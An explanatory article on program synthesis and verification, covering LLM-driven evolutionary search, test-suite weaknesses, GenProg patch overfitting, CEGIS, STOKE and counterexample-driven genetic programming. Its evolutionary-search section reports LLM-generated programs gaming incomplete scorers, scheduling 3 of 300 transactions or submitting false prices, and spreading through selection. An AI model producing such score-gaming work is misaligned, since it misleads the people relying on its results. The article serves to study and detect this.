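The percentages apply to 2024 models and human-written tests. Tests written by a language model might also reject correct programs, a case the experiment didn't cover. The limit p/(p + f) follows from arithmetic, so it also applies to newer models, as long as every attempt is independent and is run on the same tests. It does not apply to a system that adds tests between attempts or keeps revising a program after it has passed.

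### Evolutionary search with an incomplete score

Many current systems don't draw each program independently. In an evolutionary search with a language model, the model edits high-scoring programs, and the best results go back into the pool. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) examined 600 logged runs of such searches, mainly to find out whether evolution beats independent sampling given the same amount of computation, measured in tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes). For a fair comparison, they also had to check whether the winning programs did their tasks.

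The runs covered five tasks and three search methods (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve), with 40 runs of 200 steps for each combination of task and method. All runs used gpt-5-mini. Three of the tasks came from computer systems: scheduling database transactions, planning how to broadcast data between cloud regions at low cost, and scheduling requests to language models. The other two were geometry problems. One was packing circles into a square, and the other was the Heilbronn problem, which is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. For comparison, the same model wrote 8,000 independent programs for each task from the task description alone.

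On transaction scheduling, AdaEvolve's highest-scoring program scored 5.06 times the expected best score from independent sampling. It had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions, and the scorer didn't check whether the other 297 were scheduled. The program scored 21,277, while the best complete schedules scored about 4,400.

Oved and colleagues re-ran candidate programs and counted only those that scheduled every transaction. They went through each search's candidates in order and re-ran one only if its score would beat the best valid score so far, which took about six re-runs per search instead of 200. They applied the same rule to the independent samples. With equal token budgets for search and independent sampling, AdaEvolve's ratio fell from 5.06 to 1.02 and OpenEvolve's from 1.14 to 1.02. EvoX's stayed at 1.04 because all 40 of its winners had scheduled every transaction.

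| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs whose best program did this | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | 3 of 300 transactions scheduled | 3 of 120 | Ratio fell from 5.06 to 1.02 |
| Broadcast planning | A false price | 2 of 113 | Ratio fell from 1.08 to 1.05 |
| Broadcast planning | No data delivered | 2 of 113 | Less than 0.1% |
| Model serving | 2% of requests answered | 22 of 120 | None, because a separate check had already excluded them |
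| Circle packing | No invalid result | 0 of 120 | None |
| Heilbronn problem | No invalid result | 0 of 120 | None |

Three of the 120 runs (2.5%) ended in the exploit. If runs are independent and each has a 2.5% chance of ending this way, the chance that at least one of 40 runs does so is 64%. Someone who ran the search 40 times and kept the highest-scoring result would then select the exploit, because it scores much higher than any legitimate program. The model-serving programs that answered 2% of requests were common enough that, without the separate check, the highest-scoring of the 40 runs would have been one of them under all three methods.

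Selection also spreads an exploit within a run. Once a program that schedules only three transactions has the highest score, the search repeatedly gives it to the model to edit, and its descendants inherit the exploit. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had that exploit's score. A search in this state is unlikely to return to complete schedules, because they all score lower. Oved and colleagues dropped three runs because all the high-scoring programs in those runs were exploits.

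The false prices in broadcast planning were harder to detect. Each program submitted a plan with a description of the network links it used, and the simulator calculated the cost from that description instead of from the network in the task. A plan could therefore deliver all the data and still appear to cost a fraction of its true price. Rerunning the program produced the same false price, so Oved and colleagues found the error only by comparing the submitted network with the real one.

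Neither geometry task produced an invalid winner. Their evaluators check the program's output directly, and the Heilbronn evaluator rejects any result with a point outside the triangle. However, AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary search system from Google DeepMind, has found loopholes in some checks of this kind.

The audit also changed the comparison between evolution and sampling. One step of an evolutionary search used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, about six times as many as an independent sample, because the model has to read earlier programs before it edits one. When both used the same number of tokens and only valid programs counted, evolution was ahead by 5% or less on 11 of the 15 combinations of task and method, slightly behind on one, and ahead by 23% to 28% on the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem. These margins may be too low, because the comparison ended when the pool of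 independent samples ran out, while evolution's scores were still rising.

Oved and colleagues repeated the three systems tasks with another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. All 118 winning transaction schedules they checked were complete, but three broadcast winners had false prices. The same scorer can therefore let through an exploit with one model and appear sound with another, so finding no exploits among the winners is weak evidence that the scorer is sound.

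Five tasks are too few to estimate how often such exploits occur in general. The counts also cover only the best program of each run, and seven of the 120 broadcast winners couldn't be re-run. The audit looked for particular faults, such as missing transactions and false prices. A program that passed it might have another fault, so the number of invalid winners could be higher.

### Too few inputs, the wrong inputs or an incomplete score

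The wrong programs in these studies passed for three different reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

In some cases there were too few tests. One HumanEval task asks for the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT wrote a program that sorted the elements but then converted them to a set, and a Python set doesn't preserve order. The results happened to come out in the right order for the lists in the original tests, but they don't when both lists are [6, 8, 1]. This input is as short and simple as the original ones, so more tests of the same kind would probably have caught the error.

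The number of tests indicates their strength only roughly. Liu and colleagues also made a small version of HumanEval+ with about 16 tests per task, chosen largely because they had caught wrong programs from other models. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on it, close to the 76.2% it scored with all 764 tests. A selection of about 11 tests per task that ran the same branches of the reference solution as the full suite was much weaker, letting GPT-4 score 86.0%. A test can run a piece of code without using a value that makes the code fail.

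More tests don't help if they all come from the part of the input range where the program is correct. Another HumanEval task is to return the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen-6B wrote a program that also converts each positive number to an integer, so 2.5 becomes 2. The original tests contained only integers, and the program would have passed any number of additional integer-only tests. "Add, then halve" passes every test with inputs below 128 for the same reason.

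Missing inputs also help explain how wrong GenProg patches could give the right output on every test. Of the 110 patches that did so, 104 had the same effect as deleting part of the program or making it stop early. Often the tests included an input that wrongly triggered a safety check but none that needed the check, so removing it made every test pass. In libtiff, a library for image files, such patches removed a check for integer overflow and reopened a security hole that let attackers run their own code.

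Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, to see how little it took to pass these tests. Its patches passed the tests for 27 of the 105 bugs and were correct for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg.

Better tests stopped GenProg from returning wrong patches but did not help it find correct ones. Qi and colleagues corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and repeated the runs that had produced those patches. GenProg found 13 new patches, all wrong. After Qi and colleagues added tests for these too, it found none. GenProg may have found no correct patches because its search space contained few of them. A later system's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg's contained only 3 of those patches.

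The remaining cause is a score that leaves out part of the task. Even running every permitted input wouldn't reveal errors in that part. For libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program ended without reporting an error, not the image it produced. As a result, 137 patches passed even though they gave wrong outputs on the test inputs.

The script that ran the tests for the programming language PHP was itself written in PHP, and GenProg's test system ran it with the patched version of PHP. If a patch made PHP crash, the script crashed too, and the test system could count the crash as a pass. Faults in this test system let through another 167 patches. Together with those for libtiff, they make up all 304 patches that failed on their own test inputs.

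These categories can overlap, and the studies don't show how common each one is. Stroebl and colleagues read 10 randomly chosen programs that had passed the original tests but failed the enlarged ones. They found logic errors, mishandled unusual inputs, and programs that were correct but too slow for large inputs. The task description didn't make clear what the program should do with some unusual inputs, such as an empty list, so some programs counted as wrong may be reasonable readings of the task.

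An incomplete score can be easy to fix once someone has noticed what is missing. For the transaction scheduler, Oved and colleagues recommend also storing the share of the task that each candidate completed. That figure would have exposed the exploit during the search, with no need to re-run any programs.

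## How do counterexamples turn a failed check into a better test set?

When Qi and colleagues found that GenProg's patches were wrong, they added tests that exposed the errors and ran the search again. Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS, automates this cycle. ("Inductive" means that the system generalises from examples.) It needs a specification and a verifier that returns a counterexample when it rejects a candidate. The loop has four steps:

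1. The synthesiser finds a candidate that meets the specification on every test collected so far.
2. The verifier searches all permitted inputs for one on which this candidate violates the specification.
3. If no such input exists, the loop returns the candidate.
4. Otherwise, the loop adds the input to the tests and goes back to step 1.

The tests guide the search, but only the verifier can accept a program.

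In logical notation, the synthesis problem is ∃P ∀x: σ(P, x), or "some program P meets the specification σ on every input x". The formula is hard to solve directly because it combines a search over programs with a claim about every input. Solar-Lezama notes in *Introduction to Program Synthesis* (2018) that general solvers for such formulas exist but tend to be inefficient on synthesis problems. Another option is to remove the inputs by algebra, but this can make the formula grow exponentially.

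CEGIS replaces the formula with two easier queries:

- **Synthesis:** find a program P such that σ(P, x₁), σ(P, x₂), …, σ(P, xₖ) all hold, where x₁ to xₖ are the tests so far.
- **Verification:** for this fixed P, find an input x such that σ(P, x) is false.

The first query searches for a program given the inputs, and the second searches for an input given the program. An SMT solver can answer either one.

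### Programs with holes

The main ideas come from *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006). Solar-Lezama dates the name CEGIS to a 2008 paper he wrote with Bodik and Jones.

In the 2006 system Sketch, a programmer writes a partial program, marks the missing constants with `??`, and supplies a simple, slow program as the specification. In one example, the specification finds the lowest 0 in a binary word and returns a word with a 1 only in that position, so 1010 0111 gives 0000 1000. The programmer may remember only that the fast version has the form `~(x + ??) & (x + ??)`, where `~` flips every bit. Sketch fills the holes with 0 and 1. Since each hole stands for a fixed number of unknown bits, a SAT solver, which handles formulas over true-or-false variables, can answer the synthesis query. A second SAT solver verifies the result.

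Another sketch counts the 1s in a 16-bit word by repeatedly adding neighbouring groups of bits. The textbook method shifts the word by 1, 2, 4 and 8 places in turn. Sketch found a version that shifts by 1, 2, 8 and 4 places, which works equally well. Sketch also produced the most complex part of an implementation of the AES cipher in about an hour.

Solar-Lezama and colleagues limit the method to finite programs, which have inputs of bounded size and stop after a bounded number of operations. The problem is still harder in theory than a single SAT query, but the loop needed only a few such queries on real problems.

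### A run on the average function

Suppose the loop has to find the average of two 8-bit integers, rounded down, and starts with the single test (2, 4), for which the right answer is 3. One possible run is:

| Round | Test added | Candidate that fits all tests so far | Result of verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 4) | x + 1 | Wrong on (0, 0): 1 instead of 0 |
| 2 | (0, 0) | Add, then halve | Wrong on (200, 100): 22 instead of 150 |
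| 3 | (200, 100) | Halve, then add | Wrong on (1, 1): 0 instead of 1 |
| 4 | (1, 1) | (x AND y) + (x XOR y)/2 | Correct on all 65,536 pairs |

The first candidate, x + 1, is right on only 507 of the 65,536 pairs, but it passes the first test because (2, 4) is one of them. The counterexample (0, 0) rules out x + 1, along with y − 1 and the constant 3, which also pass the first test. Solar-Lezama points out that each counterexample eliminates every program that fails on the same input, which is the main advantage of adding the input to the tests instead of just discarding the candidate. *Program Synthesis: Project Overview*, a page on Bodik's research, estimates that a single input eliminates about 90% of the incorrect candidates. If each new input did this independently, six inputs would reduce a million wrong candidates to about one.

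According to the same page, counterexamples are weaker for programs whose parts run at the same time. An error in such a program may appear only under a particular schedule, meaning the order in which the parts take their steps. A schedule can include statements that other candidates don't contain, so it eliminates fewer of them than an ordinary input does.

Four tests were enough for the average because each new one came from checking the current candidate. Random tests are chosen without regard to the candidate, so they could easily miss an error that occurs only on (255, 255), as in the earlier function. An exact verifier returns that pair on the first check because it is the only counterexample.

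But the four tests do not prove the final program correct. Each pair has an even sum, so none of them tests rounding. The program (x OR y) − (x XOR y)/2, where OR keeps the digits that are 1 in at least one number, rounds the average up instead of down. It passes all four tests but is wrong on the 32,768 pairs with an odd sum. It has the same number of operations as the correct program, so the synthesiser could easily have generated it first. The verifier would then have returned a pair such as (1, 2), where this program gives 2 instead of 1, and the loop would have needed a fifth test.

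### Does the loop always end?

If the program space is finite and every query ends, the loop always ends. Each counterexample eliminates at least the current candidate, so no candidate can appear twice. The loop either finds a correct program or runs out of programs that fit the tests, which proves that the space contains no correct program. The number of inputs also limits the number of rounds, because each new candidate is correct on all earlier counterexamples, so any new counterexample must be a different input.

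These limits can be very high, so CEGIS works best when each input rules out many wrong programs. In Solar-Lezama's example, the task is to find a constant c such that x ≠ y + c for all x and y. No such constant exists, since x can always equal y + c, but a pair (x, y) rules out only one constant, x − y. With 8-bit words, the loop needs 256 counterexamples before it can report failure, and with 32-bit words it needs about 4.3 billion. Over the mathematical integers it never ends, because any finite set of pairs leaves some constant that fits.

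Solar-Lezama describes other methods that avoid this problem by steering the search towards programs that are easy to verify. Suppose a program multiplies one input by a positive constant a and another by a positive constant b, where both inputs lie between 1 and 10 and the first product must be larger. The first product is at least a and the second is at most 10b, so any choice with a > 10b is correct, and the system can find such constants without testing any inputs.

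In an infinite program space, the loop can run forever even if a correct program exists. For example, a synthesiser could always return a table of the tests so far, with 0 for every other input. If there are infinitely many inputs, the verifier can always find a new one on which the table is wrong. A synthesiser that tries programs in order of size avoids this if there are finitely many programs of each size, because only finitely many come before the first correct one and the loop tries each of them at most once. If no correct program exists, the loop may still run forever.

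CEGIS can also use a generator with no such guarantee. Polgreen and colleagues trained a neural network on about 29 million random programs. In their simpler system, an SMT solver turns the specification into examples, the network writes candidates from them, and the solver checks the candidates. If none is correct, the system gives up. Their second system uses the counterexamples to make new examples and runs the network again. It solved nearly twice as many benchmarks as the simpler system and performed about as well as a conventional CEGIS tool, though it solved a different set of problems. Random and genetic searches can use counterexamples too, as can language models that repair failed proofs.

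### Are some counterexamples more useful than others?

A candidate usually fails on many inputs, and the verifier may return any of them. Jha and Seshia (2014), in *Are There Good Mistakes?*, studied whether this choice affects which programs the loop can find. In one example, the program must accept only the points of a rectangle with corners at (−1, −1) and (1, 1), where all coordinates are integers. The search starts with a program that accepts every point. If the verifier always returns the wrongly accepted point closest to the centre, it might return (0, 2), (0, −2), (2, 0) and (−2, 0), which locate all four sides. If it returns distant points, the position of the sides is much less obvious.

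Jha and Seshia prove that minimal counterexamples, the smallest ones in some fixed order, don't increase the range of programs that the loop can find. Their proof treats a program as the set of numbers it accepts. When the verifier returns a number that the candidate wrongly accepts, the synthesiser can test each smaller number that the candidate accepts by submitting a program that accepts only that number. The verifier rejects this program exactly when the number is outside the target set, so the synthesiser can find the smallest counterexample itself. The theorem doesn't count these extra queries, so minimal counterexamples may still save time.

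A limit on the size of counterexamples has a larger effect. Suppose the target set is either all natural numbers or all except one, and the synthesiser also receives a stream of numbers that belong to the target. It can't identify the target from the stream alone, because a number that hasn't appeared yet might appear later. With an unrestricted verifier, it needs only one query. It proposes the set of all natural numbers, and the verifier returns the missing number if there is one. But a verifier that only reports counterexamples below 1,000 cannot reveal a missing number above that limit. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, state more generally that a fixed limit on counterexamples reduces what the loop can find. Such limits are common in practice, for example when a verifier examines only executions up to a certain length.

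Jha and Seshia also considered history-bounded counterexamples, which must be smaller than some correct example the synthesiser has already received. The idea comes from debugging, where an error is easier to locate when it is close to a known correct case. They conclude that, for a synthesiser with limited memory, this restriction makes some programs possible to find and others impossible. Some become possible because the verifier's answers depend on the earlier examples, so the synthesiser can use those answers to recover examples it had no room to store. A synthesiser with unlimited memory does not gain this advantage.

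Their example of the loss is a target set that contains all numbers up to some limit. Any number that a candidate wrongly accepts is larger than every correct example, so the verifier never reports it. This part of the argument seems incomplete, because the synthesiser in their model eventually receives every number in the target set and could find the limit from the largest number it has seen.

Jha and Seshia studied how many examples the loop needs when the program space is finite. They prove that solving the problem with the fewest queries is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. They also relate the number of examples to the teaching dimension, which is the number of examples a teacher who knows the target would need to distinguish even the hardest target from every other program in the space.

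The teaching dimension can be almost as large as the space. For example, a space might contain the correct average and 65,536 faulty versions, each wrong on a different pair. A teacher would have to show all 65,536 pairs to rule out every faulty version. CEGIS needs just as many if it tries the correct program last, but none if it tries that program first. The teaching dimension is therefore a lower limit only when the examples alone must identify the program. When the verifier can confirm a guess, fewer may be enough, as in the run above, where four tests were enough even though at least one wrong program passes them all.

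### Overfitting inside the loop

A candidate that fits the tests but violates the specification overfits. Padhi and colleagues define the potential for overfitting as the number of such programs in a given grammar for a given set of tests. After the first test of the average function, x + 1 and the constant 3 both count. If the grammar had no constants, neither would be available.

Overfitting can lead to a wrong final answer in a system that relies only on tests, but in CEGIS with a sound verifier it just leads to another round. If the verifier had checked only inputs below 128, the run above would have ended in round 2 and returned "add, then halve".

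Padhi and colleagues also prove that a more expressive grammar can require more counterexamples. They count the possible sequences of counterexamples. For the 8-bit average, a counterexample consists of an input pair and its correct output, so there are 65,536 × 256 = 2²⁴ possible counterexamples and about 2^(24m) sequences of up to m of them. A deterministic synthesiser proposes one candidate after each sequence, so it can propose at most about 2^(24m) different functions. If the grammar can express more functions than this, there is at least one that the synthesiser cannot reach with m counterexamples, whichever ones the verifier returns. A different synthesiser might propose that function first, but it would miss others.

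This lower limit is usually small. If all 2^100 programs in the earlier ten-instruction example computed different functions of two 8-bit inputs, every synthesiser would need at least five counterexamples for some target. But if the grammar can express every possible function, every synthesiser needs all 65,536 inputs for some target.

To see whether this matters in practice, Padhi and colleagues tested five solvers for syntax-guided synthesis. In this approach, which Alur, Bodik and colleagues set out in *Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, the user provides a logical specification and a grammar that limits the candidates. The 180 benchmarks included all 127 from the loop-invariant track of a 2018 solver competition. A loop invariant is a condition that holds before and after every pass through a loop, and each task was to find one strong enough to prove a claim about the loop's result. Padhi and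 colleagues ran each solver with six increasingly expressive grammars, for up to 30 minutes per run.

All five solvers failed on some problems that they had solved with a smaller grammar. For example, CVC4 failed on 21 such problems when the grammar also allowed multiplication by constants.

One benchmark, fib_19, shows how the number of rounds can grow. The table gives the results for a solver called LoopInvGen.

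| Grammar | What it adds | Rounds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalities | Equality between integers | No solution | – |
| Intervals | Comparisons such as < and ≥ | 19 | 0.32 s |
| Octagons | Addition and subtraction | 57 | 2.49 s |
| Polyhedra | Multiplication by constants | 57 | 2.48 s |
| Polynomials | Multiplication of variables | 76 | 55.3 s |
| Peano | Arbitrary integer arithmetic | 88 | 68.0 s |

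The smallest grammar cannot express a solution, but operations beyond those in Intervals only slowed the search. LoopInvGen found the same invariant with Polyhedra and Peano, but with Peano it first tried more complicated conditions that happened to fit the examples, such as one containing x²y > 1.

Padhi and colleagues compared pairs of successful LoopInvGen runs on the same problem with different grammars. The larger grammar was slower in 65% of pairs. Among these slower cases, the number of rounds stayed the same in 67%, rose in 27% and fell in 6%. Where it stayed the same, the extra time came mainly from searching a larger space, so overfitting wasn't the main cause of the slowdowns overall. These figures may understate overfitting because they leave out failed runs, and nobody knows how many rounds those would have needed.

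A small grammar may contain no solution, while a large one makes overfitting more likely, and the user often can't tell in advance which is best. Padhi and colleagues therefore ran several copies of a solver in parallel, each with a different grammar, and took the first solution. That solution is still valid because any program from a smaller grammar also belongs to the largest one. Without this method, the number of failures fell and then rose as the grammar grew, but with it, failures tended to keep falling for all five solvers.

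Running six copies takes a lot of computation, so Padhi and colleagues also developed hybrid enumeration, which searches all the grammars in a single process. It orders the search by a rough estimate of how many expressions each grammar has at each size. If one grammar has 5 building blocks and another has 10, it tries expressions of size 4 in the smaller grammar (5⁴ = 625) before those of size 3 in the larger one (10³ = 1,000). It also generates each expression at most once, even if several grammars contain it.

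With the Peano grammar, the parallel version of LoopInvGen typically used 5.5 times as much total computing time as hybrid enumeration. On the competition benchmarks, the winning solver, a specially tuned version of LoopInvGen, solved 115 problems in 2,191 seconds. LoopInvGen with hybrid enumeration solved 117 in 429 seconds, including two that no competitor had solved. All of these problems concerned loop invariants over integers and Booleans and came with a ready-made sequence of grammars. For other kinds of program, someone would have to design that sequence by hand.

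## How can a random or evolutionary search use tests and still return only verified programs?

The synthesiser in a CEGIS loop is often a solver that constructs a program to fit every test so far. A random or evolutionary search instead starts with programs that fail most tests and improves them by small changes, so it needs a graded score. Its results can still be as reliable as those of CEGIS if it runs an exact check on candidates with a perfect test score and returns only those that pass. These systems differ mainly in how often they run the exact check.

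### Superoptimisers before STOKE

Massalin's 1987 superoptimiser accepted the first instruction sequence that matched the original program on a set of tests, with no exact check. Schkufza and colleagues report that it handled sequences of up to 12 instructions, but only after Massalin cut the instruction set to 10–15 operations.

Bansal and Aiken added a verifier in 2006. Their system also listed short instruction sequences and ran them on tests, but it used the tests only to pick promising candidates. The verifier then proved or disproved that each candidate was equivalent to the original code. The system did this search once and stored the results in a database. It could replace at most 6 instructions at a time with at most 3.

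Listing every instruction sequence doesn't work for longer programs. The 64-bit x86 instruction set has nearly 400 operations, so there are about 4 × 10^28 ways to choose 11 of them in order, even before choosing the registers they act on. Schkufza and colleagues kept Bansal and Aiken's combination of tests and verifier but used a random search instead of listing every sequence. Their superoptimiser, STOKE, can miss a better program, so a failed search doesn't prove that none exists.

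### How STOKE chooses its next program

STOKE starts from machine code produced by a compiler, called the target, and looks for a faster program that does the same thing. Each candidate R has a cost relative to the target T:

c(R; T) = eq(R; T) + perf(R; T)

The correctness term, eq, is meant to be zero only if the two programs are equivalent. The speed term, perf, estimates the running time by adding up the average delay of each instruction. (The paper's formula for perf seems to have its sign reversed, since it would give slower programs a lower cost.)

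At each step, STOKE makes one random change. About half of these changes replace an operand, such as a register or a constant. The others replace an operation with a similar one, swap two instructions, or replace a whole instruction with a random one or an empty slot. Enough whole-instruction replacements can turn any loop-free program of up to 50 instructions into any other.

STOKE always accepts a change that lowers the cost. If the cost rises by d, it accepts the change with probability e^(−βd), where β is 0.1. This is the Metropolis rule, a standard method for random search. (One formula in the paper uses a ratio of costs instead of the difference d, but the difference follows from the paper's other definitions.) The chance of acceptance is 90% for a change that adds one wrong bit in total, 37% for one that adds 10, and only 4% for one that adds a wrong bit to each of 32 tests. The search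 can therefore get past a program that no single change improves, but it seldom accepts a much worse one.

### When STOKE runs the validator

STOKE's exact validator turns the original program and a candidate into formulas over bit vectors, then uses an SMT solver to look for a starting machine state from which the two give different results. Schkufza and colleagues measured well below 100 validations a second on their benchmarks, compared with just under 500,000 test runs. At the default 32 tests per candidate, those runs can score about 15,600 candidates a second. At these rates, STOKE's 30-minute search could validate at most 180,000 candidates or test about 28 million. The validator also returns only yes or no, so its results can't rank incorrect candidates by how close they are to correct.

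STOKE therefore calculates the correctness term in one of two ways:

- **If the candidate gets any test wrong**, eq is the number of wrong bits over all tests, plus penalties for errors such as invalid memory accesses.
- **If the candidate gets every test right**, STOKE runs the validator. Then eq is 0 if the validator proves equivalence and 1 if it doesn't.

When validation fails, the solver's counterexample becomes a new test. This changes the cost function during the search, but Schkufza and colleagues report that few failed validations are needed before the tests reliably predict whether a program will pass validation. Adding counterexamples doesn't help with the always-zero program, which never reaches the validator because it gets some bits wrong on the tests.

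STOKE draws the random number that decides acceptance before it runs the tests. If the current program's cost is 40 and the number is 0.5, STOKE will reject any candidate with a cost above about 47, so it can stop testing a candidate as soon as its running cost passes that limit. On one benchmark, this almost tripled the number of candidates STOKE could score per second.

The other refinement gives credit for a correct value in the wrong register. STOKE compares each expected result with every register of the same size, counts the wrong bits in the closest one, and adds a penalty of 3 if that register is the wrong one. The penalty keeps the cost above zero until the value is in the right register, so the looser score does not make it easier for a wrong program to reach the validator. A search with the strict score did only slightly better than random guessing in the time that a search with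 the looser score took to reach zero cost.

### What STOKE found

STOKE's best-known result is for Montgomery multiplication, a large-integer calculation in the cryptography library OpenSSL. STOKE started from 116 lines of unoptimised compiler output and found an 11-instruction program that was 16 lines shorter than the compiler gcc's fully optimised version and ran 1.6 times as fast. The program was also slightly faster than the assembly code that experts had written for OpenSSL. It uses a single instruction to multiply two 64-bit numbers into a 128-bit result, while gcc's version does four multiplications and combines the results.

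An early version of STOKE rarely matched code written by experts. No series of small improvements leads from the compiler's code to a different algorithm, so the search would have had to build the new algorithm beside the old one, raising the cost at every step, before deleting the old code. Schkufza and colleagues solved this by splitting the search into two phases. The synthesis phase starts from random instructions and ignores speed. The optimisation phase starts from programs already known to be equivalent to the target and includes both correctness and speed in the cost, which lets it pass through incorrect programs on the way to faster correct ones. Because the search only estimates speed, STOKE finishes by measuring the actual running times of the programs whose cost is within 20% of the lowest and returning the fastest.

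The validator's solver can't handle two or more 64-bit multiplications, so STOKE treats multiplication as an unknown function that gives equal results for equal inputs. If two programs agree for every such function, they also agree for real multiplication, so this doesn't cause false positives. But it can cause false negatives, because the validator can't use even basic facts such as x × y = y × x. Schkufza and colleagues say that STOKE verified the Montgomery program automatically, but they don't explain how the validator could prove that one multiplication can replace several without using more facts about multiplication.

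STOKE works only on code without loops, so in a program that doubles every number in a linked list, it could improve the loop's body but couldn't move a repeated memory access out of the loop. The result was slower than gcc's. On the three *Hacker's Delight* tasks where synthesis failed, the optimisation phase alone still produced code about as fast as the production compilers'.

Better proposals can make such a search more efficient without weakening the exact check. *Learning to superoptimize programs* describes a version of STOKE that learns which changes to try. On test programs based on *Hacker's Delight*, the lowest cost found with the ordinary uniform choices averaged 53.7% of the starting cost. Learned probabilities lowered this average to 31.8%, and a neural network that also took the program's instructions as input lowered it to 31.5%. On these similar tasks, almost all of the improvement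 came from learning which operations and kinds of change are useful in general.

### Counterexamples in genetic programming

Katz and Peled ran a model checker on every candidate in their search for mutual-exclusion protocols. They also tried the SMT solver Z3 in place of the model checker. For each condition in the specification, Z3 looks for an input on which the program violates the condition and one on which it satisfies it. The results show whether the program satisfies the condition on no inputs, only some, or all.

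Almost any program is right on some inputs, so the solver's three levels provide little guidance. Katz and Peled therefore turned each counterexample into a test for later candidates. The score combines the solver's levels with the results of these tests, which run faster than a solver query.

In the first example, the program had to return 0 exactly when its input is one less than a power of two. Within a few seconds, the search found a program that adds 1 to the input and takes the bitwise AND of the sum and the original input. For an input of 7, the two numbers in binary are 1000 and 0111, which have no 1s in the same position, so the result is 0.

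The next task was to compute the average of two integers. Z3 refuted the candidate "add, then halve" and then "halve, then add", and each counterexample became a test. The search then found (x AND y) + (x XOR y)/2, which Z3 proved correct. Katz and Peled don't report how often such runs succeed.

The search did not guarantee correctness for programs that must work with any number of processes. No algorithm can check every such program for every size, so the search ran the model checker on particular sizes and starting values and accepted a program that had passed enough of these checks. Each check is exact for its own case, but together they cover only a sample of the possible cases. The search kept the cases on which earlier candidates had failed and tested new candidates on them.

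Katz and Peled also used this method to repair a published protocol for coordinating processes. One evolutionary search looked for an arrangement of processes that made the protocol fail, and another looked for a version that worked on all the failing arrangements found so far. The searches found a real error and a one-line repair, but this doesn't prove that the repaired protocol works for every arrangement.

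### Counterexample-driven genetic programming

Krawiec, Błądek and Swan (2017), in *Counterexample-Driven Genetic Programming*, developed a more general method, known as CDGP, and measured how often it succeeds. It starts with 500 random programs and no tests. In each generation, it does the following:

1. It runs every program on the tests collected so far and scores it by the tests it passes.
2. It sends each program that passes all of them to Z3.
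3. If Z3 proves a program correct, the search stops and returns it.
4. Otherwise, the counterexamples become new tests, and the search makes the next generation by exchanging parts between high-scoring programs or replacing parts at random.

The first generation has no tests, so every program passes and Z3 checks all 500. The resulting counterexamples provide the first useful scores.

A counterexample contains only an input, but a test also needs the correct output. In the 2018 journal version of *Counterexample-Driven Genetic Programming*, Błądek, Krawiec and Swan obtain it by querying the solver for an output that satisfies the specification on this input, and then for a different one. If no other output satisfies the specification, the input and the first output form an ordinary test.

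If the specification allows several outputs for an input, a test that expects one of them would unfairly fail programs that return another, so the search has to run the solver each time it scores a program on that input. The same problem arises when a specification relates several calls of the function, such as f(x, y + 1) = f(x, y) + 1, because one output cannot be judged without the others. Błądek and colleagues left such specifications out of their experiments because they would need too many solver queries.

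### How often CDGP succeeds

Krawiec and colleagues compared three versions of the search. The first, described above, verifies only programs that pass all tests. The second verifies every program, even those that have failed a test. Such a program can't be correct, but verifying it may produce a new counterexample. The third works like the first, but when a program fails verification, it adds a random input to the tests instead of the counterexample. A run of any version counts as a success only if it ends with a proven program, so the comparison shows how well the tests guide the search.

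The 12 tasks were functions of two to five integers, such as finding the maximum or the median, or deciding whether the inputs are in order. There were 30 runs per task. In one experiment all versions had the same number of generations, and in the other they had the same amount of time, up to 30 minutes depending on the task. The table shows average success rates over the 12 tasks, calculated from the published rates.

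| Programs verified | New tests | Success, equal generations | Success, equal time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Counterexamples | 84% | 83% |
| Only those that pass all tests | Counterexamples | 69% | 78% |
| Only those that pass all tests | Random inputs | 83% | 40% |

These figures are for searches that use lexicase selection. To choose a parent, lexicase selection goes through the tests in random order and drops every program that fails, until one is left. It can select a program with a low total score if that program passes a rare, difficult test. In most comparisons, it did better than selecting parents by the number of tests they passed.

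Given the same number of generations, random tests did as well as counterexamples but took much longer. On the median task, for example, runs averaged 788 seconds with random tests and about 90 seconds with counterexamples.

Part of this difference comes from the experiment's design. Krawiec and colleagues gave the random-test version 1,000 programs instead of 500, to improve its chances of drawing important inputs. In the first generation all 1,000 passed the empty test set, so the search immediately added about 1,000 random tests, and every later program had to run on them. The published test-set sizes support this explanation. For the maximum of two numbers, the random-test version ended a run with about 988 tests, the number of distinct pairs expected among 1,000 random pairs from the range used. The CDGP version that verified only passing programs ended with about 24.

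The 2018 study removed this difference by using 500 programs in both methods, and CDGP still found correct programs more often. Krawiec, Błądek, Drake and colleagues explain in a shorter version of *Counterexample-Driven Genetic Programming* that this success could not be assumed, because a solver's counterexamples reflect its own search methods and might have guided an evolutionary search poorly.

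Verifying every program had only a small advantage when time was equal, and nearly all of it came from one task, Sum2, where the success rate was 100% instead of 43%. All versions failed at the task of finding a number's place among four sorted numbers.

### How many tests should a program pass first?

Błądek and colleagues introduced a threshold q, the share of tests a program must pass before the search verifies it. They tried values from 0 (verify every program) to 1 (verify only programs with perfect scores) in steps of 0.25. They then ranked 28 versions of the search, 20 using counterexamples and 8 using random tests, by success rate on the integer tasks. The four versions that used counterexamples with q = 0.75 took the first four places. With the standard evolutionary search and lexicase selection, the average rank was 4.6 for q = 0.75, compared with 8.3 for q = 1 and 11.2 for q =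 0.

Błądek and colleagues suggest a reason for each result. With q = 1, one difficult counterexample can stall the search for many generations because no program passes it together with all the other tests. The search adds no new tests during that time, and a small test set distinguishes poorly between programs. With q = 0, the search collects many tests that check the same thing, which reduces the influence of the few that check something else. For example, when the program must return the maximum of four numbers, (2, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 1, 1) both check whether it can return the first input.

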